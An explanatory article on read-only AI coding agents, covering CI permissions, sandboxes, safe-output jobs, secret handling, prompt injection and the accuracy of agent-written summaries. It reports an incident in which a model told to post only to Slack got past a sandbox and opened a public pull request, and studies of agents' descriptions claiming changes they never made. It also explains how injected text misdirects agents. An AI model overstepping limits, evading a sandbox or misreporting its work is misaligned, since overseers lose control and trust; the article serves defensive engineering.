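# Read-only AI agents in software engineering

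## What is a read-only AI agent, and why do teams use one?

A read-only AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that examines a software project and makes proposals to the people who maintain it but cannot carry them out. It may read source code, proposed changes, descriptions of servers and networks, or engineers' notes from past outages. It then produces something for a person to act on, such as a summary, a warning about a bug, a draft test, or a suggested fix.

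An agent works in a loop. The model picks a tool, such as a file search or a test runner, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step until it has something to report. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 92 studies, lists planning, the use of external tools and self-correction over several steps among the traits that separate agentic systems from models that only answer prompts. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real case from the logs of Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, in which an agent had to check an update to outside software that the project uses. The agent fetched the differences between versions 2.4.1 and 2.5.0, partly to look for security problems, and posted its verdict as a comment.

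### One change, from request to production

A hypothetical online shop limits customers' invoice uploads to 5 megabytes and wants to raise the limit to 20. Engineers have to change two lines, one in the application's code that sets the limit and one in a Terraform file that sets how much memory the server has. Terraform is a tool for infrastructure as code (IaC), which means engineers describe servers, networks and access rights in text files, and the tool creates or changes the real ones to match.

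The change starts as an issue, a written request in the project's tracker. An agent could help at this stage by finding the file that holds the limit and pointing out that the request doesn't mention the mobile app. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* recommends using agents this way, to compare a specification with the code and flag what is ambiguous.

An engineer then opens a branch, which keeps her work separate from the main version, edits the two lines and records the change as a commit. She opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the main version and shows them the old lines next to the new ones. (GitLab calls this a merge request, and Meta calls it a diff.) GitHub's launch in 2008 made this way of working popular, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). An agent could write the summary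 that reviewers read first.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build the program and run its tests. Suppose one test fails because it still expects the application to refuse a 6-megabyte file. An agent could read the log and explain the failure. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in the OpenVINO project that investigates every failing check on a pull request and posts a single comment describing each failure and a possible remedy. An agent could also draft the missing test for a 20-megabyte file and run it in a throwaway copy of the project.

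Next a colleague reviews the change. A reviewing agent could report that the proxy server in front of the application has its own limit of 10 megabytes, so large uploads would still fail. People miss this kind of fault easily, because the line that causes it is nowhere in the pull request. Small changes can hide serious faults in plain view too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would have broken authentication; the company's reviewing agent flagged it as critical, and the engineer fixed it before the merge. (Anthropic sells the agent.)

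A read-only agent takes no part in approving or merging the change. A person with permission approves the pull request, and the two lines are then merged into the main version.

Deployment puts the new version on real servers. For the memory setting, Terraform can print a plan listing what it would create, alter or destroy, so someone can check it before applying it. An agent could read the plan and warn that the server will restart. Application code often goes out in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change at the company typically passes peer review, automated tests and a gradual rollout, after which engineers watch the logs and can roll it back quickly. If uploads start to fail that evening, an agent could search old incident records for something similar and suggest a likely cause, but someone else would have to roll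 back the change.

### What the term rules out

A workable definition of a read-only agent is one that may read project material and make proposals to people, but cannot change the code base, the infrastructure or the approval state of a change. This definition is based on the agent's effects because the term "read-only" is not literally accurate. Posting a comment writes to the hosting platform's database, and running a test writes files to disk.

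| Action | Allowed? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read code, logs, infrastructure plans, incident records | Yes | Leaves the project as it was |
| Post a comment or open an issue | Yes | People can ignore it |
| Edit files and run tests in a throwaway copy | Yes | The copy disappears, provided the tests cannot reach live systems |
| Hand over a patch that a separate step turns into a pull request | Yes | The main version stays as it was until a person merges |
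| Push a commit to the repository | No | Changes the code base |
| Approve or merge a pull request | No | Decides the fate of a change |
| Deploy, apply an infrastructure plan, restart a live server | No | Changes production |

Elastic, a search-software company, gives one of its agents nearly the same list, which Khelifi and colleagues reproduce. The agent may read, edit files locally, run tests, comment, and create issues and pull requests, but it may not push or commit directly.

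Pull requests are a difficult case because each one needs a branch with a commit on it, and something has to write that branch. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows product, the agent leaves its proposed writes in a holding area, and a separate job with its own permissions applies only the kinds of writes that the project declared in advance. The agent never holds the write credential. Labels also need care. A workflow in the KubeStellar project adds the label "triage/accepted" to certain issues, which marks them as accepted for work and doesn't change any code. But if a project's merge rules treated a label as approval, a read-only agent could not be allowed to add it to a pull request.

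The definition excludes some products that people describe as safely limited. Farrag and Saber (2026) note in *Where Accountability Lives* that GitHub's coding agent writes commits and opens pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. It is not read-only, because it writes commits. The "assist" level in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, meets the definition because the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. At the next level, "approve", the agent makes changes itself, some of them only after the user confirms.

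Even agents that write code rarely decide what gets merged. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of 29,585 pull requests, classed the approver as an agent in only 54, or 0.24% of the merged pull requests. In 33 of those 54, a person had already finished the review and a bot account only carried out the merge. The study does not establish whether this is because teams distrust agents with this power or because the tools do not offer it by default.

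### The case for starting here, and the case against

One reason to begin with a read-only agent is that a wrong proposal does no damage until somebody acts on it. If the agent in the example had made up the proxy's 10-megabyte limit, the reviewer would have lost a few minutes looking for it. An agent with write access might have changed the proxy to fix a problem that didn't exist. Read-only access doesn't prevent all harm, though, because an agent that can read a password can repeat it in a comment. And if a reviewer accepts every suggestion without reading it, the agent has write access in practice.

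The other reason is that each proposal leaves a record, so teams can see over time how often the agent is right. LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), by an engineer who spent two years building agents that diagnose outages, makes this argument. Every successful deployment the engineer had seen started with an agent that could investigate and report problems but not fix them, and teams considered write access only after dozens or hundreds of investigations. The article recommends at least 30 days of "shadow mode", in which only an evaluation team sees the results, followed by a read-only period in which everyone sees them, and then automatic responses to a few kinds of problem. It draws on one engineer's experience and gives no accuracy figures.

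To build such a record, somebody has to go back and check the agent's output, because an engineer's acceptance is weak evidence that the agent was right. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which draws on a fintech start-up's pull requests, warns that counts of approvals and elapsed times do not show what a reviewer read. Anyone can run a proposed test, but checking a summary takes someone who knows the code. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that agents had got furthest in the kinds of work, such as testing, where running something settles whether the output is good. Only 13 of their 92 studies took place in industry, so this is mostly a finding about research prototypes.

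The time people spend checking the agent's proposals counts against these benefits. Suppose that checking a proposal takes three minutes whether or not it is right, and that a right one saves ten. The agent then has to be right more than 30% of the time to save any time overall, even before counting the harm from wrong proposals that slip through. OpenAI concedes that agent review does not necessarily speed up pull requests, though it says the practice prevents defects. It also says that engineers ignore wordy comments as easily as they ignore noisy automated style warnings.

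*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues for removing the human approval step for most changes. Agents would approve these based on test coverage, security scans and a written trace of their reasoning. People would approve only high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The paper points out that contributions to open-source projects already wait weeks for a maintainer. If a team is short of reviewers' time, a read-only agent may make the shortage worse, because it adds comments to the review queue but can't make any of the decisions.

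That objection is strongest in routine review, where a person must read the change anyway. It is weaker during an outage, when the engineer is already searching for the cause and a good lead shortens the search. In both settings, it is a stronger argument against keeping an agent read-only forever than against starting that way, because a team that skips the read-only trial has no data of its own for deciding which changes could skip human review.

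### More code than people can review

Reviewers' time has become scarce largely because agents also write code. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to agents. If both increases applied to the same diffs, each developer would be sending out about three times as many lines as a year before. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Meta has responded in part by letting an automated system approve and land some low-risk diffs, which goes well beyond read-only access.

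Anthropic reports similar growth, with code output per engineer tripling in a year, and says that reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. The company gave these figures while launching a review product, so it had a motive to stress the problem. It has since reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Even so, there is much more code to review.

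### How many projects use agents, and for what

Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, counted agents in the CI of public projects. They began with 196,938 GitHub repositories, each with at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year, chosen without regard to whether they used agents. Their tool searched the history of each project's workflow files, which are stored in the project and tell GitHub's CI service what to do, for signs of 12 named agents. These signs were a vendor's ready-made step, a command that starts an agent, Copilot's reserved setup file or the header that GitHub's Agentic Workflows leaves behind. A stored key for an AI service did not count on its own.

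Two of the researchers checked a sample of 576 matches by hand. They confirmed 96.1% of the ready-made steps and 98.8% of the Agentic Workflows, but only 81.9% of the commands, some of which merely installed or named an agent. The tool also misses some agents, since 11 of 200 unflagged workflows with suggestive keywords ran one. Subject to those errors, 6,345 repositories, about 3% of the total, had used an agent this way at some point. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%.

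In early October 2026, 9,265 workflows contained an agent. Judging by the files, 38.4% were for review, 34.4% for triage (sorting and labelling incoming issues), and only 5.7% for implementation. So most of the agents in projects' CI do work that a read-only agent can do, although a review workflow may still run with a credential that permits far more.

The 5.7% figure is probably too low an estimate of how often agents draft changes. Khelifi and colleagues labelled 288 Agentic Workflows files by hand and found that 33.3% contained instructions to create or alter project files, including documentation. Their files all came from one product, and each could have several labels. Ogenrwot and colleagues instead inferred the purpose of each workflow, and they warn against treating those labels as ground truth.

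Many projects stop using their agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories have no agent workflow left after one month, 20% after three months and 44% after a year. Another 174 repositories removed theirs on the day they added them. Some of these removals reflect a single decision across many projects. For example, 33 repositories belonging to Pulumi, an IaC company, dropped their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories for R packages stopped on 13 September 2026. A project that moves its agent into a shared workflow kept elsewhere also appears in this data to have quit.

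Failed runs may partly explain why projects removed their agents. In the *GH-AWTrace* collection, which covers only Agentic Workflows, Khelifi and colleagues found that 31.7% of 562,877 execution logs came from failed runs. The agent was not always at fault; in one case the model provider rejected the login halfway through the job. Neither dataset records why a project removed its agent.

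## How is write access withheld, and what does that leave exposed?

A team can withhold write access by limiting the credentials, tools, files and network connections it gives an agent. It usually needs to limit several of these, because each limit leaves gaps that another has to cover.

### Telling an agent not to push, and stopping it

The simplest way to keep an agent from pushing code is to write "do not push" in its prompt. This works only if the model keeps track of the instruction and gives it priority over everything else it reads. Denying the job's credential write access to the repository works even if the model ignores the instruction, because GitHub's servers then reject the push.

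OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that the company had told to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed a public benchmark's conflicting instructions, got past a sandbox restriction and opened a public pull request on GitHub. Because both the instruction and the sandbox failed, the incident is an argument against relying on instructions alone or on a single technical barrier. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

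Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse when they share a file. The KubeStellar workflow that marks issues as accepted for work, which Khelifi and colleagues reproduce, has a block of settings followed by a page of prose instructions. The agent's instructions are to add two particular labels and post no comments. The settings allow three labelling calls but don't list the allowed labels, so only the prose limits the agent to those two. The settings also give the workflow permission to write to issues, which covers comments as well as labels. The project could have enforced both rules through permissions by listing the allowed labels and using a read-only token.

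### Four barriers around the agent

The first barrier is the token, a temporary credential that the platform gives a CI job when it starts. The token has a list of permissions. With `contents: read`, a job can fetch the code, but GitHub will reject its commits. GitHub's Agentic Workflows product (gh-aw) compiles a file of settings and prose, like KubeStellar's, into an ordinary CI job with read-only permissions by default. A project can set permissions separately for code, issues, pull requests, deployments and so on, or grant none to an agent that only computes something. In strict mode, the compiler rejects files that include write permissions.

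One of the exceptions, `id-token: write`, lets the job request a short-lived identity token that cloud providers such as AWS accept. GitHub points out that this permission can't change anything in the repository. It could still let the agent change servers if the cloud account allows that identity to. The compiler prints a reminder to check the cloud account's settings, but it can't check them itself.

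A token's permissions limit only the requests made with that token. If a developer's personal key is stored in a configuration file on the machine where the agent runs, an agent that finds the key gains whatever access it gives.

The second barrier is the list of tools that the agent may call. The surrounding program refuses calls to any tool that isn't on the list. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives an example in which the agent may read an issue, list commits and search code, but has no access to the tools that delete a repository or change the rules protecting a branch. Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In gh-aw, a separate gateway program starts these services in their own containers and holds their credentials.

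A tool list is only as restrictive as its broadest tool. A general command line lets the agent run any program on the machine. Even a narrow tool such as "run the test suite" runs whatever code the project's tests contain, including code that the pull request has just changed. A control below the tool list therefore has to limit what a running command can access.

The operating system can withhold write access through the file system. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that gh-aw runs the agent in a container where the host machine's files are read-only. The agent can use the compilers and interpreters already installed there but can't replace them with altered versions. It could still read sensitive files, so GitHub also covers selected folders with empty ones. The home and temporary folders stay writable because many coding agents break otherwise. Giving the agent a throwaway copy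 of the project offers similar protection.

The fourth barrier, network limits, stops the agent from sending what it has read to an arbitrary server and from fetching material from unvetted sites. In gh-aw, the container's web traffic goes through a proxy that allows only listed domains, and the set-up program gives up its ability to change the routing rules before the agent starts. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy that OpenAI applies when its own engineers use Codex, its coding agent. The policy lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

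The domain list leaves a gap because an agent that works on GitHub projects needs some route to GitHub, and anyone can read what it posts on a public project. Neither a firewall nor a read-only file system can determine whether a particular comment should be posted, so that check requires a separate step after the agent has finished.

### A review job that can only read

Suppose the online shop that is raising its upload limit wants an agent to review pull requests. It sets up two CI jobs. The first runs the agent with a token that can read code and pull requests but can't write anything. The agent saves a file of findings, each with a path, a line number and a comment, and the job ends.

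The second job has a token that can write to pull requests, but it runs no model and no code from the pull request. It treats the agent's file only as data and checks each entry against a schema, which fixes the fields an entry must have and the values they may take. Then it posts at most ten comments.

| In the agent's file | What the second job does |
| --- | --- |
| A warning about the proxy server, attached to the line that raises the limit | Posts it |
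| A comment without a line number | Rejects the entry as malformed |
| A comment on a file that the pull request doesn't touch | Rejects it, because the path is not among the changed files |
| A request to approve the pull request | Rejects it, because the schema has no entry of that kind |
| Thirteen valid comments | Posts ten and drops three |
| A well-formed warning about a limit that doesn't exist | Posts it |

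The last row shows that a schema can check form but not truth. The limit of ten is also a risk, because one of the three dropped comments may have been the important one unless the agent sorted its findings by severity first.

The second job's token could also approve the pull request, because the permission to post reviews includes approvals. The job doesn't do this because its program contains no command for approving. Trusting the program is reasonable because it is short and does the same thing every time, so an engineer can check it by reading all of it, which isn't possible with a language model.

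gh-aw offers this arrangement ready-made, and GitHub calls each limited action that a project declares for the writing job a "safe output". Going by GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the shop could write roughly this:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request-review-comment:
    max: 10
  submit-pull-request-review:
    allowed-events: [COMMENT]
```

The top half sets the agent's token. The bottom half lets the agent request up to ten comments on lines of code (the default limit) and one review, which can only be a comment. The last line is easy to leave out, but without it the agent may also submit reviews that approve the change or request changes, and a request for changes can block a merge. Either kind of review would alter the pull request's approval state, so the agent would no longer be read-only. GitHub recommends the comment-only setting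 for automated reviews because it keeps the feedback visible without leaving a lasting block on the merge.

After the agent exits, fixed filters check its requests against the declared list, enforce the maximum numbers, and strip out credentials and unwanted links. Another job then gives the saved requests, any proposed patch and the original prompt to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. The second agent has no write permissions and returns only a pass or a fail. If it returns a pass, separate jobs make the writes, each with only the permissions it needs. For example, commenting on an issue requires write access to issues, while opening a pull request requires write access to code and pull requests.

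GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository under this design. That depends on the container software, the operating system and the gateway working as intended, and GitHub acknowledges that a failure in one of them may undo the guarantees that rely on it. The AI check is the weakest part because, by default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it is checking, so text that misleads one could well mislead the other. Projects can supplement the AI check with conventional scanners such as TruffleHog, which searches for credentials.

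The name "safe output" can also mislead. Safe outputs include closing a pull request, pushing commits to its branch, approving a CI run that is waiting for permission and, as an experimental feature, merging. All of these go through the separate job, but if a project declares the merge action, its agent can still get code merged, subject to any policy checks. Anyone checking whether a gh-aw agent is read-only therefore has to read its list of safe outputs as well as its token permissions.

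Cloudflare's review system looks similar in structure, but it is not read-only. The company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised agents that examine a merge request and return structured findings. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, judges severity and posts a single comment. Although the specialised agents only report what they find, the system also approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems.

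### Read-only and planning modes

Developers also run agents on their own machines, where no second job separates the agent from the project. Most coding agents offer a restricted mode for this, but modes called "read-only" or "plan" follow quite different rules. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* for Claude Code, and Continue's *What is Plan mode?* for its own coding agent.

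| Agent and mode | What runs without asking | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, read-only, approval on request | Reading files and answering questions | The user can approve edits, commands and network access |
| Codex, read-only, approval never (meant for CI) | Reading files | Refused |
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | The user decides on most edits, commands and network access |
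| Claude Code, plan | Reading files and, where auto mode is available, commands that a second model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code, dontAsk (meant for CI) | Tools that the team approved in advance | Refused |
| Continue, Plan | Reading, searching, fetching web pages and all MCP tools | File edits and terminal commands are unavailable |

Of these, only the Codex setting for CI is read-only by its own rules. Claude Code's dontAsk mode can be read-only if the team puts only harmless tools on its list of allowed tools. Continue's Plan mode is stricter than Claude Code's plan mode because it removes the terminal, but it leaves every MCP tool available. The agent can presumably still create tickets or change a database while it plans if the developer has connected a service that can do this.

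Claude Code's plan mode lasts only until the user approves the plan, after which the agent can start editing. This suits a developer who wants to see the approach before the agent carries it out. A team that never wants the agent to write needs a different mode, or rules that apply in every mode. Anthropic provides "deny" rules, which block a tool even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

These products also enforce their modes at different levels. OpenAI uses operating system controls, Seatbelt on macOS and bwrap and seccomp on Linux, so the restrictions apply to any command the agent starts. A separate setting controls when the agent asks the user. Anthropic similarly separates the two. Claude Code's permission mode controls whether it asks before acting, and an optional sandbox limits what a running command can reach. Continue describes its mode as a filter on the list of tools.

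In all three, the mode is set outside the model. Anthropic notes that users can't switch modes by asking Claude in the chat and have to press a key or change a setting instead. If a chat message could change the mode, so could any text the agent read and mistook for one.

Approval by a second model falls between an instruction and a permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing agent. This check is stronger than an instruction because the agent under review can't overrule it, but unlike a token's list of permissions, it depends on a model's judgement of each case.

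Developers rarely get read-only access unless they choose it. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code normally starts terminal sessions in auto mode. Codex recommends a mode that can edit the project for folders under version control, where changes are easy to undo, and read-only mode for other folders. Administrators can limit which modes developers can choose. OpenAI's configuration for its engineers allows read-only mode and a mode that can write to the project folder, but not the mode that turns off the sandbox.

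### What projects declare

Ogenrwot and colleagues also recorded which safeguards the agent workflows in their dataset declare. Of the workflows that an issue or comment can trigger, 85% restrict who may trigger them, but only 19% declare what the job's token may do. Workflows that run on a schedule or by hand have less need to keep strangers out, and more of them declare token permissions than restrict who may trigger them.

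The remaining 81% may not have full write access, because a job whose workflow file omits permissions gets the default of its repository or organisation, which may be read-only. Nobody can tell from the file which default applies. An administrator could also loosen the default for an unrelated reason, which would widen the agent's access without any change to the workflow. Declaring the permissions takes two or three lines and makes the agent's access clear from the file.

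The `pull_request_target` trigger can expose a repository's secrets to a job started by an outsider's pull request, but only 55% of the 327 workflows that use it restrict who can start them. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a safer default for gh-aw, where agent workflows on the ordinary pull request trigger ignore pull requests from forks (copies of the project that outsiders control) unless the project opts in.

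The same dataset includes 1,120 gh-aw source files. Of these, 50.8% set their own network policy and 2.7%, or about 30 files, explicitly configure sandboxing. The second figure is probably a poor measure of how many agents run unprotected, since gh-aw puts the agent in a container even when a file doesn't configure sandboxing. It is closer to a count of projects that changed the setting or chose to state it explicitly. All of these figures describe what the files declare, and Ogenrwot and colleagues caution that they are not definitive security assessments.

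Khelifi and colleagues labelled the prose in 288 gh-aw files, ignoring the settings block. More than 93% of the files set constraints on the work, but only 25.0% contained any kind of safety instruction, and 9.4% (27 files) included instructions for handling text that might be intended to misdirect the agent. A file with a read-only token and a tight list of safe outputs would still count among the other 90.6% if its prose didn't mention this danger, even though it is better protected than a file with a warning and a write token. The warning is still worth adding because it may stop the agent from wasting a run or posting something that is allowed but foolish.

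### Secrets that the agent can read

Read access is enough for an agent to leak a password in a comment, so it matters which secrets the agent can read. According to GitHub, an agent with a command line could find credentials in places such as configuration files, login keys and the logs of earlier jobs. Terraform's state files, which record how a team's servers are configured, can also contain credentials.

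The best defence is to keep secrets off the machine while the agent is running. The agent has to call its model provider, which normally requires a key, so gh-aw keeps the key in a separate proxy that forwards the calls. The proxy hides the key, but code inside the container can still use it by sending calls through the proxy, and GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to check which code is making them. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs what the environment needs, then removes them before the agent starts.

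Any remaining secrets can leak through the agent's outputs, so gh-aw checks those too. For example, an agent may attach a text file to an issue by giving the file's path. The part of the system that reads the file has no write permissions, and it rejects paths inside folders that usually hold credentials, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`. The job that creates the issue receives only the text and never opens a path that the agent chose.

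Filters work best on text with a recognisable form, such as most access tokens. Other confidential material, such as a customer's name in an incident record or an unannounced feature, is harder to catch because it looks like any other text. An agent that reads private material and comments in public could repeat these details in its own words. Limiting what the agent reads is safer. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories. The setting can only narrow the access that the agent's own token already gives.

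### Text that misdirects the agent

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Agents in software projects are exposed to it because most of their work is reading what other people have written, including issues, comments, code and web pages. The model receives all of this as text, along with its real instructions, and has no reliable way to tell the two apart. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct class of weakness in CI, because the misdirected agent acts with the workflow's permissions.

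Restricting who can start the agent is a common defence, but most ready-made components leave projects to set this up themselves. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions for GitHub's CI service, some of which turned out not to use a language model, and found that only 21 explicitly controlled who could invoke them. The restriction is also only a partial defence, because an agent started by a trusted maintainer may then read an issue written by a stranger, which leaves it as exposed as if the stranger had started it.

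Other defences restrict or clean the text that reaches the agent. GitHub's integrity filter can hide material below a chosen level of trust, so that an agent sorting issues sees only approved content. This works well for a team's internal tasks but badly for a public project that wants help with newcomers' reports, which the filter would hide. gh-aw also removes links to untrusted sites and disables embedded markup before the agent sees the text, but this can't remove a misleading sentence in plain English. Codex by default takes its web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says that this reduces the exposure, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted.

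None of these defences is complete, so GitHub plans for them to fail. In its threat model, it assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. Even without secrets or a write token, a misdirected agent can still flood a project with pointless issues or post objectionable links, so GitHub limits the number of safe outputs and filters their links. gh-aw also logs the agent's network traffic, model calls and tool calls so that engineers can work out afterwards what happened.

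All these output checks inspect only what the agent asks to post, so they can't detect a missing comment. If something in a pull request leads a reviewing agent to fail to report a real fault, its review still passes every filter. A team can limit the damage by not treating a review that raises no problems as evidence that a change is safe.

### Advice that a person carries out

The controls described above can all work as intended and still not stop an engineer from making a harmful change that the agent recommended, because the engineer makes it with their own credentials. How often engineers over-rely on the agent and accept wrong advice depends more on the engineers than on the agent's permissions.

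Proposals that affect the controls themselves need closer reading than others. The repository for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, has an agent that investigates CI failures and another that attempts repairs. Khelifi and colleagues describe a third workflow there that reviews both agents' output and maintainers' feedback each day, then proposes edits to the agents' instructions in a draft pull request. After maintainers rejected a change to a cryptography test, this workflow proposed a rule that such cases should go to the engineers responsible for that area. People reviewed and merged the resulting pull request.

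In that case the new rule narrowed what the agents would attempt. A proposal to widen an agent's token permissions or add an entry to its safe outputs would arrive the same way, and might be only a line or two in a longer change. gh-aw lets a project mark files as protected, so that a change to one of them can become an issue for people to review instead of a pull request. The workflow files that define the agent's own permissions are an obvious choice to protect.

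## How reliable are summaries of code and pull requests?

Engineers ask agents for two kinds of summary. One explains existing code to newcomers, such as what an invoice module does and which other parts depend on it. The other explains what a pull request changes and why. Most summaries roughly match the code, but a wrong one can read as smoothly as a right one.

This matters most for newcomers, who most need an explanation and are least able to check it. When *GazePrinter* (2026) asked participants, mostly novices, how long they would need to understand a new code base, most said hours (14 people) or days (8 people). They turned to AI most often for help, ahead of Google. *LACY* (2026), which describes a tool for introducing engineers to a code base, cites evidence that AI tools help people who already know the code more than people who have to learn it.

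### What the agent looks at

Suppose the engineer who raises the shop's upload limit also changes the virus scan. The diff, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, looks like this:

```
 def save_invoice(file):
-    if file.size > 5 * MB:
+    if file.size > 20 * MB:
         raise FileTooLarge()
-    scan_for_viruses(file)
+    if file.size <= 8 * MB:
+        scan_for_viruses(file)
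     store(file)
```

The shop used to scan every invoice it accepted. It now accepts invoices of up to 20 megabytes but scans only those of up to 8, and the reason isn't in the diff.

An agent can look for the reason elsewhere. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) notes that coding agents commonly have tools for opening files, searching code and reading version history. A read-only agent can have all of these. Here, a search for `scan_for_viruses` might show that the function calls an outside service that rejects files over 8 megabytes. The call graph, a map of which functions call which, might show that the website and the email importer both use `save_invoice`, so the change affects both. The history might show that a colleague added the scan after an infected invoice reached the accounts team. In the linked ticket, someone might ask for larger uploads because customers photograph their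 invoices, without mentioning viruses.

The agent can now explain the new limit, but it still can't determine whether the engineer planned another scan for large files or just wanted the errors to stop. It should report that it found no stated reason for the limit and leave the question to her.

Pull requests often have no linked issue. The AIDev collection contains 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, but only 4,923 links from pull requests to issues, so at most 15% of the pull requests have a recorded link. According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the rationale and context of a change, and an agent given only the diff has the same difficulty.

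### Three ways to get it wrong

| Summary of the diff | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| "Raises the invoice limit from 5 to 20 MB. Stops scanning invoices over 8 MB for viruses; I found no stated reason." | Faithful |
| "Lets customers upload invoices of up to 20 MB, and scans larger files in the background to keep uploads fast." | Invented purpose: no code scans them later |
| "Raises the invoice limit from 5 to 20 MB." | Omission: leaves out the scan |
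| "Raises the limit for all customer uploads to 20 MB and scans only the smaller ones." | Wrong scope: only invoices change |

The invented purpose is the worst of these errors, because a careful reviewer would have asked what the change was for, and the summary supplies a made-up answer. The omission is the hardest to notice from the summary alone, because everything the summary does say is true.

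*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) includes a real case in which a model misstated the scope of a change. The model described a change to Nomad, a tool for running programs across many servers, as a fix for protocol version 3, but the added line applied only to versions below 3.

### How often it happens

Liu and colleagues had three small models write commit messages for the same 268 commits, then labelled them by hand. Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of the messages were hallucinations, mostly statements that conflicted with the code. The labellers could not judge another 5.6% to 16.4% without knowing more about the project. Current agents should do better, because the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters and worked from the diff without searching the project.

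*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate, but from a cruder test. The researchers scored 23,247 agent-written descriptions on whether the length suited the size of the change, whether the file types mentioned were among those changed, and whether the wording fitted the kind of task. They found that 406, or 1.7%, scored low enough to count as seriously mismatched. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent.

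The invented background scan would probably pass all three checks, because it is about the right length, mentions no wrong file types and sounds like a new feature. Against the researchers' own labels for 600 pull requests, the test had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 54.8%. If those figures held for all pull requests, the true rate would be about 2.4%. It could be higher still, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the range of scores. Most pull requests score high, so even a small proportion of missed errors among them would add many to the total. The researchers also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate when they set the threshold.

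Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4%, the main fault was claiming changes that the code didn't contain, and in 22.0% it was omitting significant changes. Another 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. They advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the missing changes were work that an agent announced but never finished.

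Projects accepted only 28.3% of the badly described pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. Unfinished work may help to explain it, because reviewers would reject such work however well the agent described it.

These agents all described their own changes. A read-only agent that summarises a colleague's pull request starts from a finished diff, so it has no abandoned plan to report by mistake. It also lacks the engineer's instructions, so it is probably more likely to guess why the change was made. The pull requests came from AIDev, whose data end on 1 August 2025, so the rates are for agents more than a year old.

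### How researchers score summaries

The oldest method compares a summary with a reference, usually the original developer's text. BLEU, a common score, counts the word sequences that the two share. A good summary can score low if it uses different words, and such summaries are common. In Liu and colleagues' labelled sample, 16.4% of the messages from one model, Qwen2.5, meant the same as the developer's, while 44.4% differed in meaning but were informative and plausible. A small false detail also barely lowers the score. The model with the highest BLEU score on this task hallucinated in 19.5% of its messages, compared with 14.2% for Qwen2.5.

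The developer-written reference may also be worse than the model's summary being compared with it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions, some written by developers and some by five models. Nine people rated the summaries, with three rating each one. On a five-point scale for how well a summary covered the content of a Java function, GPT-4-turbo's summaries averaged 4.68 and the developers' comments averaged 2.97.

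Newer scores compare meaning instead of exact words. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) used one to compare samples of agents' and people's pull requests. Agents did better on messages for single commits (0.72 against 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) and slightly worse on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). They conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into one account, but a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence for that. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their diffs.

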